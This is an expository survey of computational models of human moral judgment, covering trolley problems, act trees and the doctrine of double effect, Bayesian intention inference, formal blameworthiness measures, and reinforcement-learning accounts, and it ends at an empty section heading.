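# Computational models of morality: why none is established, and how one for language systems could be tested

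## What would count as an established computational model of morality?

A computational model of morality is an explicit procedure that takes a described situation and returns a moral judgment, such as "permissible", "wrong" or "blameworthy". Explicit means that someone other than the inventor could run the procedure, by hand or on a computer, and get the same answer. The handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* traces work on such models to two main sources, the empirical study of how people judge and behave, and philosophical ethics. Researchers have proposed many models, some to understand the human mind and others to build machines that act acceptably. None has become the default among specialists from rival schools, and none covers every step from an ordinary sentence to a moral judgment.

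Crockett (2016), in *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, notes that researchers had long used mathematical models to study perception and learning before anyone applied them to moral psychology. Many theories of moral judgment are still verbal. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational ethics* that a verbal theory usually makes only qualitative predictions, such as that people will choose X more often in some circumstances than in others. A computational theory has to give a particular answer for a particular input.

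### From a situation to a verdict

In mathematical terms the model is a function *f* from a set of described situations to a set of judgments. Writing one down is easy:

1. List everyone whom the act harms.
2. If the list is empty, return "permissible".
3. Otherwise, return "wrong".

This rule fails on an example from *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), in which a father hurts his daughter by plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. The rule returns "wrong". It also fails when a man shoots at his neighbour and misses. Nobody is harmed, so the rule returns "permissible", but *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that people condemn a failed attempt as just as wrong as a successful one. Adding a line about intention would fix the gunman's case but not the father's, because he also causes pain knowingly, so the model needs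 to include the reason for his act.

The toy rule also has a gap before line 1. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Brush your teeth with laundry detergent." No word in that sentence denotes harm. Readers infer the harm from what they know about detergent, and the toy rule contains no instruction for making that inference.

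Two invented cases, both known as trolley problems, have become the standard test material. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops it but kills him. In an experiment that Malle describes, 65% of participants said diverting the trolley was permissible. Far fewer people usually accept pushing the man.

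The toy rule condemns both acts, and a rule that minimises deaths permits both. No rule based only on the numbers of deaths and survivors can reproduce the usual pattern, because those numbers are the same in both situations and the rule would have to give the same verdict. The calculation must include some other feature of the situation, and much of the disagreement between rival models is about what that feature is.

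Philosophers have three well-known kinds of answer. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. In the simplest version of this view, the two trolley cases are equivalent. Deontologists hold that rightness depends on duties and prohibitions, and a prohibition on using a person as a mere means could forbid the push but allow the switch. Contractualists hold that it depends on what the people affected could agree to.

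### How people judge and how they ought to judge

All three are normative theories, meaning that they are about what is actually right. Descriptive theories are about what people think is right and how they arrive at that view. Psychologists have borrowed some of their vocabulary from the philosophers. Awad and colleagues list four things that theories of moral psychology take to drive judgment, alone or in combination: emotion, rules, calculations of utility, and mechanisms based on agreement. The last three correspond roughly to deontology, consequentialism and contractualism, but a psychologist who proposes that people calculate utilities is not claiming that they are right to do so.

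Whether a model is meant to describe moral judgment or prescribe it affects what counts as success. Suppose two drivers back carelessly out of a parking spot and one of them happens to hit a bystander. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reports that people blame that driver more. A philosopher may well consider the extra blame a mistake, since the two drivers were equally careless, but a descriptive model still has to reproduce it. Guglielmo finds the converse problem in an early model by the psychologist Kelly Shaver, in which an observer assigns blame only after considering and rejecting the offender's excuses. That may be a good ideal, but there is no evidence that people necessarily proceed in this order, and Shaver meant the model as a prescription.

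The two standards sometimes conflict in public policy. A German commission on autonomous vehicles prohibited the use of victims' ages in deciding whom a car should spare, while research on public opinion found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. One model cannot match both the commission and the public. Whether a model of moral judgment is established is a descriptive question, so the model should match the public's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

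### Three levels of explanation

Even two descriptive models may not be competing, because they may explain moral judgment at different levels. In work on vision published in 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any information-processing system. Qu and colleagues, who apply the scheme to moral decisions, describe them as the computational level (the system's goal), the algorithmic level (the rules it applies) and the implementation level (how a physical system such as the brain carries out those rules). For a pocket calculator, the computational level is addition and its purpose, the algorithmic level is the routine of adding digits and carrying, and the implementation level is the circuitry. A person adding with a pencil performs the same computation with a different physical system, and possibly by a different routine.

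Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, work at the computational level. They represent a moral situation as a network whose nodes are the beings or groups that matter and whose links show who affects whom. A course of action *α* in a world *ω* then has the value

*M*\*(*α*, *ω*) = Σ *γ*ᵗ *U*(*s*(*t*)), summed over all times *t* from 0 onwards,

where *s*(*t*) is the state of everyone at time *t*, *U* is the total welfare in that state, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later times. No finite agent can work out the whole sum. It has to economise on breadth (how many beings and links it represents) or on depth (how many steps ahead it looks). Kanwal and colleagues suggest that the familiar ethical theories are efficient shortcuts for different combinations of the two. The formula is exact, but they deliberately leave the content of *U* open and endorse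 no particular values. Until someone supplies a welfare function, the framework returns no verdict on the footbridge, and so it makes no prediction there that an experiment could refute.

Cushman (2013) offers an account at the algorithmic level. He borrows a distinction from computational neuroscience between two ways of learning and choosing. One assigns value directly to a type of action based on past experience, while the other uses an internal causal model of the world to predict an action's outcome and assigns value to that outcome. The two can lead to different judgments in the footbridge dilemma, because a shove may have a negative value regardless of its outcome. At the implementation level, May, Workman and colleagues review the neuroscience of moral judgment. They report that the field began with the brain areas associated with reason and emotion in sacrificial dilemmas and has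 since moved on to a wider range of moral evaluations and to models of learning.

These three lines of work could all be correct. A brain scan that supports a division between reason and emotion does little to show that people are approximating Kanwal and colleagues' sum. A complete account would need all three levels, and a fair comparison has to be between candidates meant to answer the same question.

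### Several judgments under one name

The function's output must be defined as carefully as its input. Malle lists what psychologists have measured as moral judgment: how negative a behaviour is, whether it is wrong, whether it is acceptable, permissible or appropriate, whether the agent should do it, how much blame the agent deserves, and how immoral the agent is. He sorts most of these into four classes. Evaluations rate how good or bad something is and can apply to anything, including accidents. Norm judgments classify an action as permissible, required or forbidden, typically before anyone has performed it. Wrongness judgments identify intentional violations of a moral norm and depend on the agent's reasons. Blame judgments concern how much reproach a person deserves for what happened.

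Guglielmo describes an experiment, published by Cushman in 2008, in which judgments of wrongness and blame depended on different facts. Participants read about Jenny, who is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burnt. Judgments of wrongness followed her desires and beliefs and hardly changed with the outcome. Blame also followed her desires and beliefs, but it rose when the partner got burnt. A model that fits the wrongness ratings perfectly will therefore mispredict blame, and pooling the two sets of ratings would produce a target that matches neither.

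People can also judge the same act both wrong and permissible. Big Think, in a journalistic summary of this research, reports that they often judge pulling the lever in the switch case this way. Small changes in wording matter too. "Permissible" and "not forbidden" are equivalent in formal logic, but Malle cites survey research in which ordinary people did not treat them as equivalent. A modeller therefore has to specify exactly which question the model answers.

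It is also not always clear what the right answer to a given question would be. Malle cites a study in which participants judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief changed how bad they found the act but not how wrong they judged it. Kupfer and colleagues cite other studies in which people judged the same misdeed less wrong when a relative or friend committed it. The published results therefore conflict on whether wrongness depends on who did the deed, a fairly basic fact about the function to be modelled.

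### What acceptance would require

The literature has no agreed criteria for when a computational model of morality counts as established. Six requirements seem reasonable, given the purpose of such a model and the complaints reviewers make. The model should be stated precisely, cover ordinary cases, predict new ones, describe the process that produces moral judgments, include a way to get its inputs from raw language, and be adopted outside the group that proposed it.

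The chapter *Computational modeling of moral decisions* argues that building a model forces researchers to formalise the components of thought and how they operate. *Bounded Morality* shows that a precise statement can still leave moral verdicts open.

Coverage is harder to achieve, because research on moral judgment has dealt overwhelmingly with harm and fairness, at the expense of loyalty, authority and purity, as Guglielmo found. Most experiments also use short written stories, cartoons or puppets, and Kupfer and colleagues warn that real wrongdoing is often subtler and more ambiguous. Their review also suggests that a fixed formula will not be enough. In one American study, strong partisans made less allowance for an accident or a good reason when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. A model that gives intention a constant weight would fit only half of those data.

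A model must also predict judgments that were not used to build it. A table of ten thousand survey answers would reproduce those answers exactly but could not predict the answer to a new case. Awad and colleagues give the example of rationing beds and ventilators in an outbreak of a new disease, where there may be no closely analogous human judgments to copy. Getting such cases right is evidence that a model has captured a principle.

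A model could give the correct verdicts without explaining how people reach them. People distracted by a second task can tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than people who can concentrate. Distraction does not change their judgments of failed attempts in the same way. Kupfer and colleagues take this as a sign that overriding the reaction to a harm requires mental effort. A function from situations to verdicts cannot represent such an effect unless it includes the steps of the calculation and the effort they take.

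Many otherwise careful models start from facts such as "the agent intends harm" and leave the work of extracting them from language to whoever prepares the input. Cushman's participants did not have to work out what Jenny wanted, because the story told them. Guglielmo objects that people usually have to infer such facts, and that an inference about one (she knew it would burn him) affects the inference about another (she wanted it to). Wording adds another difficulty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, contrast "shoot those immigrants" with "let's donate a boat for them to go home". Both express hostility to the same people, but a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) may reject the first and accept the second.

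Adoption matters because independent researchers test parts of a model that its inventors had no reason to doubt. Guglielmo complained in 2015 that researchers often studied models in isolation and took support for one part as evidence for the whole. Adoption is a social criterion, however, and a poor model can become popular.

Many computational models of moral judgment already exist. Awad and colleagues cite formal accounts of how people infer intentions, how children learn moral rules from little evidence, and how people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. More recently, *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) represents moral judgment as a template with two nodes, an agent and a patient (the one acted upon), and describes computational moral cognition as an "emerging field". However, Awad and colleagues listed a model that precisely captures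 human moral judgments among their outstanding questions, and they allowed that some ethical concepts may be impossible to formalise.

Researchers have not settled on the parts of such a model either. Liu and colleagues recently listed four for training language models: the action, its consequences, the moral foundations it touches, and moral sentiment, meaning the attitude a text expresses towards the act. The moral foundations are proposed basic kinds of concern, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Liu and colleagues present their list as one pathway among several and say that no linguistic theory fixes the steps. A follow-up by Chen and colleagues keeps the first three components but has no separate question about sentiment. All seven researchers behind the original list are among the nine behind the follow-up, so the reuse is not yet independent adoption.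 Neither version has a separate step for the agent's beliefs and desires, although judgments of wrongness depended on them in Cushman's experiment.

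## How can a model represent what someone did and intended?

The action is the first component on Liu and colleagues' list, and a single verb such as "hit" captures very little of it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly got up from her chair. Observers may blame the agent more if the agent meant to hit her than if the agent meant to show eagerness to answer a question. The movement and the damage are the same in both versions, and only the intended effect differs.

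A model therefore needs a structured description of the act that records who caused what, which events were means to other events, what the agent foresaw but did not intend, and whether the agent did the harm or let it happen. It also needs facts about the person affected. Kupfer and colleagues mention that person's consent, capacity for suffering and perceived deservingness. Consent is part of what distinguishes a surgeon who cuts someone open from an attacker who does the same.

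### Universal moral grammar

The best-known proposal for such a description comes from John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) takes its framework from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers know rules of grammar they cannot state. An English speaker hears at once that "the dog black" is wrong, but usually cannot say why. Mikhail thinks moral judgment works similarly, and that theorists should reconstruct the unstated rules from people's verdicts. Like Chomsky, he distinguishes competence (what people know) from performance (how they use it on a given occasion, with lapses of memory and attention). In Marr's terms, he works mainly at the computational level.

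His method is to ask people for their intuitions about carefully selected cases, drawn mostly from branches of law such as crime and torts. He treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers, who readily see human acts in terms that a court could use. A trolley story does not come in those terms, so the reader has to convert it. Mikhail's account of the conversion runs roughly as follows:

1. **Temporal structure.** Pick out the descriptions of what the agent did and what happened, and put them in order of time.
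2. **Causal structure.** Split verbs such as "kill" into an act and its result (doing something that causes a death), and link the events by cause and effect.
3. **Good and bad effects.** Mark a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good.
4. **Intentional structure.** Identify the agent's goal. Without evidence to the contrary, assume that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Whatever lies on the causal path to the goal is a means, and other effects are side effects.
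5. **Deontic structure.** Find the acts that fall under a prohibition, such as battery or homicide, and note where in the structure they occur.

A model can represent what someone did and intended with a diagram called an act tree. Its trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement at the bottom to the goal at the top, and side effects branch off the trunk.

In the switch case, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the trolley, to preventing five deaths. A branch leaves the trunk where the trolley turns and leads to the trolley's collision with the man on the side track and then to his death. In the footbridge case, the trunk runs from pushing the man, through the trolley's collision with his body, to stopping the trolley and preventing five deaths. Only the man's death is on a branch, because the plan would work just as well if he survived.

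If the death is a side effect in both cases, a rule against intentional killing cannot explain why people reject the push. Mikhail uses a rule against intentional battery, which in law means harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. He combines it with the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that excuses some otherwise forbidden acts. The doctrine permits an act with good and bad effects if the agent intends the good effects, the bad ones are not intended as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. How people weigh the two is a separate problem. Mikhail's version also requires that no better alternative be available. The doctrine excuses the contact in the switch case, where it is on a branch, but not in the footbridge case, where it is on the trunk.

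The loop case allows a sharper test. The side track curves back to the main track just before the five people, so the diverted trolley will still reach them unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. The agent throws the same switch as before, but the plan now depends on the trolley hitting the man.

| Event | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | throws a switch | pushes a man | throws a switch |
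| Trolley hits the man | side effect | means | means |
| The man dies | side effect | side effect | side effect |
| Five people survive | goal | goal | goal |

Mikhail found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case than in the ordinary switch case. Both cases involve the same numbers of dead and saved and the same movement by the agent, so the pair is strong evidence that people attend to the causal path. More people accepted a variant of the loop case in which a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley, so that hitting him is again a side effect.

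In the main rival account, Joshua Greene and colleagues attribute moral intuitions to an interplay between emotional responses inherited from our primate ancestors and a capacity for abstract reasoning. An aversion to shoving people cannot explain the loop result, because nobody shoves anyone in that case. But people are usually much more willing to accept the loop than the footbridge, and Mikhail's two rules do not predict this difference, because both cases have the same pattern in the table. Position in the tree and physical force, or something like it, both seem to influence the verdict.

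### Working out an intention from a choice

An act tree puts an effect either on the trunk or on a branch, but observers are often unsure what someone was trying to do. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that can represent this uncertainty. The model describes the agent's situation with an influence diagram, a network with nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and utilities (how much the agent values each outcome). Solving the diagram means finding the choice with the highest expected utility.

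They test for intention counterfactually, by deleting from the diagram some of the outcomes that the agent could foresee and solving it again. If the best choice changes, and no smaller deletion would have changed it, the agent intended the deleted outcomes.

In the switch case, the agent values the survival of the five at 5 units, the death of the one at −1, and throwing the switch at slightly less than 0. Deleting everything about the man on the side track doesn't change the agent's choice, so hitting and killing him were side effects. Deleting the five leaves the agent no reason to throw the switch, so saving them was intended. In the loop case, deleting the man's death doesn't change the choice, but deleting the collision removes what stops the trolley. The agent therefore intended to hit him but not to kill him. These results match Mikhail's tree, although the procedure uses no legal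 categories.

Observers do not know the agent's utilities, so the model infers them from what the agent did. By Bayes' rule, once the observer has seen an action *A*, the probability of a set of intentions *I*, desires *D* and norms *N* is proportional to the product

*P*(*D*, *N*) × *P*(*I* | *D*, *N*) × *P*(*A* | *I*).

The first factor represents what the observer expected of the agent beforehand. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assigned a low prior probability to the agent wanting anyone dead. This is a graded version of Mikhail's presumption of good intentions, and strong evidence can overturn it. For example, someone who diverts a trolley from one stranger onto five was probably not trying to rescue anyone.

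To get from intention to permissibility, the model combines two scores. One falls as the probability of an intention to harm rises, and the other rises with the net number of lives saved. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose an observer sees someone save five people at the cost of one and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent meant harm. The intention score is then about 0.80 and the lives score about 0.77, for an overall permissibility of roughly 0.80. If the agent saves one at the cost of five, and the observer puts the chance of a harmful intention at 60%, the total drops to about 0.13. (The two probabilities are invented here, but the formula and weights are those of the model.)

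Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each read about a man called Hank, who throws a switch to divert a trolley from a main track to a side track. Across 11 arrangements, the tracks held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. Participants judged whether the act was permissible, whether Hank acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted in order to save those on the main track. They also judged whether he most likely believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count. In every arrangement, they were more inclined to judge that Hank intended to save than that he intended to kill, although his act did both. They accepted the act more readily as the number saved rose and the number killed fell. They also found it more acceptable to divert the trolley from a brother onto two strangers than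 from one stranger onto two. When Hank saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95. Both correlations are high, but they describe averages over 11 closely related situations, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on situations that were not used to fit the model. All 11 also have the layout of the ordinary switch case, so the experiment tested inferences about whom Hank valued but not the distinction between means and side effects that motivated the model. They relied on the published loop result for that distinction.

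Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also proposed a case that needs planning over several steps. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty third track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward five people, but this seems fine if the agent intends to throw the second. The model handles this case because an intention covers the whole plan, whereas a method that evaluated one action at a time would classify the first throw as wrong. They left the experiment for later work.

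### Degrees of blameworthiness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) separates responsibility into whether the act caused the outcome, how blameworthy the agent is for it, and whether the agent intended it. The paper defines each using a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In the switch case, let *A* be 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. The equations are then *O*₁ = 1 − *A* (the five die if the agent does nothing) and *O*₂ = *A* (the one dies if the agent pulls).

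The simplest definition of a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. This definition fails when there is a backup. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his rock and broken it if she had not. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. The definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use handles this case by holding some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

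Blameworthiness depends on how much difference the agent could have expected to make. For an act *a*, an alternative *a*′ and a bad outcome *φ*, let

*δ* = max(0, Pr(*φ* if the agent does *a*) − Pr(*φ* if the agent does *a*′)).

The degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a*′ is then

*db* = *δ* × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*,

where *c* is the cost of each act to the agent and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. A large *N* means that cost hardly excuses anyone. The agent's overall blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value over all the alternatives.

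Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. For an agent who does nothing, *δ* for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent's blameworthiness for that death is also 0.8 if pulling the lever has no extra cost. If the cost of pulling it is 5 units higher than that of doing nothing and *N* is 20, blameworthiness is 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.6. Blameworthiness for the other five deaths is 0 in either case, since the agent could not have prevented them.

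The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a drug's dangers because he never read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities these people ought to have had. This seems right, but it makes the input depend on a normative standard that the formula does not supply.

The formula treats doing nothing as one more value of *A*, so it assigns as much blame for letting someone die as for killing when the probabilities and costs match. Psychologists, however, have repeatedly found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. A modeller could adjust the costs to reproduce this asymmetry, but then it would come from the modeller and not from the theory.

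The formula also leaves out intention. Someone who pulls the lever in the ordinary switch case has a blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, because it was certain to follow and would not have happened otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, much as in the 2015 model. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. A simple counterfactual test of this can fail when an agent has more than one motive. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if Rufus were going to die anyway, and likewise for Sibella, so under the simple test he intended neither death. The solution is to consider both deaths together and find the smallest set of outcomes that removes his motive when held fixed.

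A more serious problem in the loop case is that what the agent intends depends on the choice of variables. If the model has one variable for "the trolley hits the man" and another for "the man dies", the agent intends the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence and suggest that the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine one event without the other. Mikhail's analysis depends on a similar choice, because it works only if the tree lists the contact separately from the death.

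Some of the formula's predictions are surprising enough to be worth testing. In a well-known example, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that another man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he hadn't poisoned him. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he caused it and meant to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because they think such certainty never occurs in practice, but many people would probably still blame Jones. The formula can also give every fisherman on an overfished coast a low score, because each could reasonably expect the others to overfish whatever he did. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen score close to 1, but how to divide that score among them is an open question.

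### Judging what people see

The participants in these studies read stories. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) instead showed participants animations of simple shapes representing an agent, a patient and a fireball that burns the patient on contact. Only the agent can see the fireball. An earlier approach, Moral Kinematics, derived moral judgments directly from visible features such as distance and speed. Sosa and colleagues propose that observers first work out what the agent wanted and what part the agent's action played in the outcome.

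A model can infer how much someone wanted an outcome from the effort they put into causing it. In an early draft, Sosa and colleagues assume that people choose actions to maximise reward minus cost. On this assumption, someone who goes to great trouble to push another person into a fireball must have expected a large reward from the harm. The model therefore adds up the physical force the agent uses to cause the harm, and predicts that people will condemn the agent in proportion to the total. It leaves out effort that doesn't contribute to the harm, such as running in circles beforehand. The published version also includes the agent's causal role.

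In the first of three experiments, 46 people compared pairs of clips and chose the worse agent. In 79% of choices, they picked the agent who had made more effort. The prediction held in ten of the eleven pairs and failed clearly in the other, where only 26% chose the agent who had made more effort.

The third experiment was the most informative, because separate groups rated effort, causal role, responsibility and badness for the same 20 clips. Effort had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of how bad the agent was, and adding causal role did not improve the prediction. For ratings of responsibility, effort alone gave a correlation of 0.83, and adding causal role raised it to 0.95. This difference resembles the one between wrongness and blame in Cushman's welding study.

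The comparison with plain visual features was closer. In the second experiment, a model with eight such features, including whether the agent moved, fitted the average ratings better than the psychological model, which used effort and causal role (0.97 against 0.91). On ratings left out of the fitting, neither model was clearly better. In the third experiment, the psychological model predicted left-out ratings clearly better, but its inputs there were other participants' ratings of effort and causal role. The effort calculated by the physics simulation correlated with badness at only 0.72. There is therefore good evidence that people judge an agent to be worse when they see more effort, but weaker evidence that the simulation measures effort as people do.

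### Is the grammar innate?

Mikhail holds that the rules and concepts behind moral judgment are to some extent inborn, as Chomsky held for language. The later models do not depend on this claim. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail starts by asking whether aspects of Chomsky's theory are a useful model for a theory of moral cognition.

Mikhail offers two main arguments. The first is that people can judge indefinitely many new cases, which no memorised list could cover, so the mind must contain rules that generate the verdicts. The second is that children seem to know more about morality than their experience could have taught them. Chomsky's followers call this argument the poverty of the stimulus. Mikhail also cites evidence from child development, anthropology, linguistics and neuroscience. He describes this evidence as mixed and inconclusive, and claims only modest support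 for an inborn moral faculty that resembles the language faculty in some respects.

Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that people everywhere seem to have moral rules but finds the evidence for innateness unpersuasive. Universality alone does not show that the rules are innate, because every society has to restrain violence among its members and each could have arrived at a rule against battery independently. Martin (2012), in the master's thesis *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, concludes that either people lack the innate rules and concepts that the moral grammar model attributes to them, or it is the wrong kind of model.

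Cultural differences are a further difficulty for the theory of an inborn moral grammar. The entry *Morality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the relative importance of intentions and outcomes appears to vary across contexts and people, and that some scholars regard it as a major dimension of cultural difference. A defender can reply, as linguists do about the variety of languages, that the inborn grammar leaves some settings for upbringing to fix. This is coherent, but every added setting makes the theory harder to refute.

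Research on learning challenges the poverty argument more directly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) cites work by Nichols and colleagues that treats moral learning as statistical inference to explain why people tend to learn rules about acts rather than outcomes. Roughly, the argument is that a child who hears ten reprimands, all for things someone did and none for things someone let happen, can reasonably conclude that the rule is about acts, without any inborn prohibition. If the rule covered both acts and omissions, and half of all violations were omissions, ten acts in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) likewise proposes a minimal set of capacities for learning a moral theory from sparse and noisy examples, including a general way of factoring other people's interests into one's own decisions and a method of inferring how much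 weight others give to each principle.

A nativist can reply that this child already distinguishes doing something from letting it happen, and that a learner needs those concepts before it can apply statistics to them. That reply seems correct, but it supports only inborn concepts, and Mikhail proposed inborn rules as well. The trolley results do not show whether the rules are inborn, because adults would give the same verdicts if they had learned them. A modeller can use act trees without answering that question.

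### From a text to an act tree

Modellers cannot yet use an ordinary paragraph as input to these theories. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew the influence diagrams themselves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the variables to whoever builds the causal model, and in the loop case that choice determines whether the agent counts as intending a death. Sosa and colleagues worked with simulated scenes in which the computer already had every position and force. Mikhail's procedure does begin with a story, but it includes instructions such as "identify the causal structure" without a program that can carry them out.

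The task is hard because texts leave out much of what the tree requires. "She threw the switch and the trolley hit the man" is true of both the switch case and the loop case. To decide whether the collision belongs on the trunk or on a branch, a reader needs to know where the track goes next and that a heavy body can stop a trolley. Liu and colleagues have the language model list the actions in a text, so the same system extracts the actions and has its moral judgment tested.

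## How can a model weigh consequences against rules?

An act tree can record that pushing a man off a footbridge uses him as a means and saves five people. A model also needs a way to combine these two facts into a verdict when a rule conflicts with a good outcome.

Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known psychological account of this conflict. As Cushman summarises it, a controlled process counts lives and favours sacrificing one person for five in both trolley cases. An automatic emotional process, triggered only in the footbridge case, reacts against harming someone at close quarters. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the form of consequentialism that seeks the greatest total welfare, and refusing it "deontological". These labels describe only the response, and people may give either response for reasons unrelated to the theory it is named after.

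The evidence comes from several kinds of experiment. Participants took longer to make utilitarian judgments while doing a second mental task, but only in cases like the footbridge. In those cases, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring feelings into decisions, gave fewer deontological responses. Healthy people gave more of them after taking a drug that raises serotonin. In brain scans, utilitarian judgment is associated with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports controlled thought.

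Cushman accepts that there are two processes but doubts that one is emotional and the other rational. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move people to act unless they also care whether the five live. The supposedly emotional process has to detect physical force and distinguish a means from a side effect, which takes a good deal of information processing.

### Values of actions and values of outcomes

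Cushman instead distinguishes between valuing actions and valuing their predicted outcomes. The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward and punishment. Researchers in that field call valuing actions model-free and valuing predicted outcomes model-based, because only the second uses a causal model of the world.

The basic model-free step is

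*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + *a* × (*r* − *Q*(old)),

where *Q* is the stored value of the action, *r* is the reward or punishment that followed, and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a child hits a playmate and gets a scolding worth −10. If the stored value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, it falls to −5 after the first scolding, −7.5 after the second and −8.75 after the third. The child can then forget all three scoldings and still avoid hitting. Values also spread backwards in time. If raising a fist usually comes before hitting, the algorithm treats the bad value of hitting as if it were itself a punishment, and raising a fist acquires a negative value too.

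The model-based calculation starts from beliefs about causes. Suppose the child believes that hitting will hurt the playmate with probability 0.9, values that pain at −10, and would get back a toy worth 2. The value of hitting is then 0.9 × (−10) + 2 = −7, so both procedures count against hitting.

The two procedures give different values once the outcome changes. Suppose the child grows up to be an actor who has to hit a plastic doll on stage. The causal model predicts no pain, so the model-based value rises at once to the value of the performance. The stored value of hitting is still −8.75, and only further experience will change it. The model-free procedure has the advantage that it needs little computation, because it looks up one number, whereas a model-based search grows rapidly with the number of possible actions and outcomes.

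Cushman and other researchers asked volunteers to perform pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a baby doll against a table. The volunteers' peripheral blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion, and they narrowed more than when the volunteers watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar movement that did not look harmful. The volunteers did not expect anyone to be injured, so an expected injury cannot explain the difference.

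A related survey links this aversion to moral judgment. Participants rated how upset they would feel at stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which only looks harmful, and at seeing a footballer break his leg, a bad outcome they did not cause. Aversion to the action strongly predicted disapproval of sacrifices in trolley-type dilemmas, even when the tests were two years apart. Aversion to the outcome predicted it weakly at best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does not capture people's tendency to judge killing more harshly than letting die. Cushman's account offers a reason for this tendency, which is that a person who lets someone die may have performed no action that could carry a bad value.

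Cushman's theory faces an obvious difficulty because hardly anyone has been punished for pushing a man off a bridge. He cites evidence that people can also learn the value of actions by watching others or by instruction, and the value of pushing could presumably carry over from ordinary shoves. But Ayars, in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that very little evidence supports a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. She adds that people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong, and that the theory can accommodate the effect of intention only with unsupported assumptions. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* supports one step in Cushman's argument, since people leaned towards the model-free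 procedure when the harm would fall on somebody else. The theory still has to explain how people get from finding an action aversive to judging it wrong.

The model also needs weights for combining stored and model-based values, and neither algorithm sets them. Suppose the stored value of pushing is −8 and the model-based value of saving a net four lives is +4. With equal weights, the total is −4 and the model rejects the push. If the model-based value counts three times as much, the total is +4 and the model accepts it.

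### The price of an electric shock

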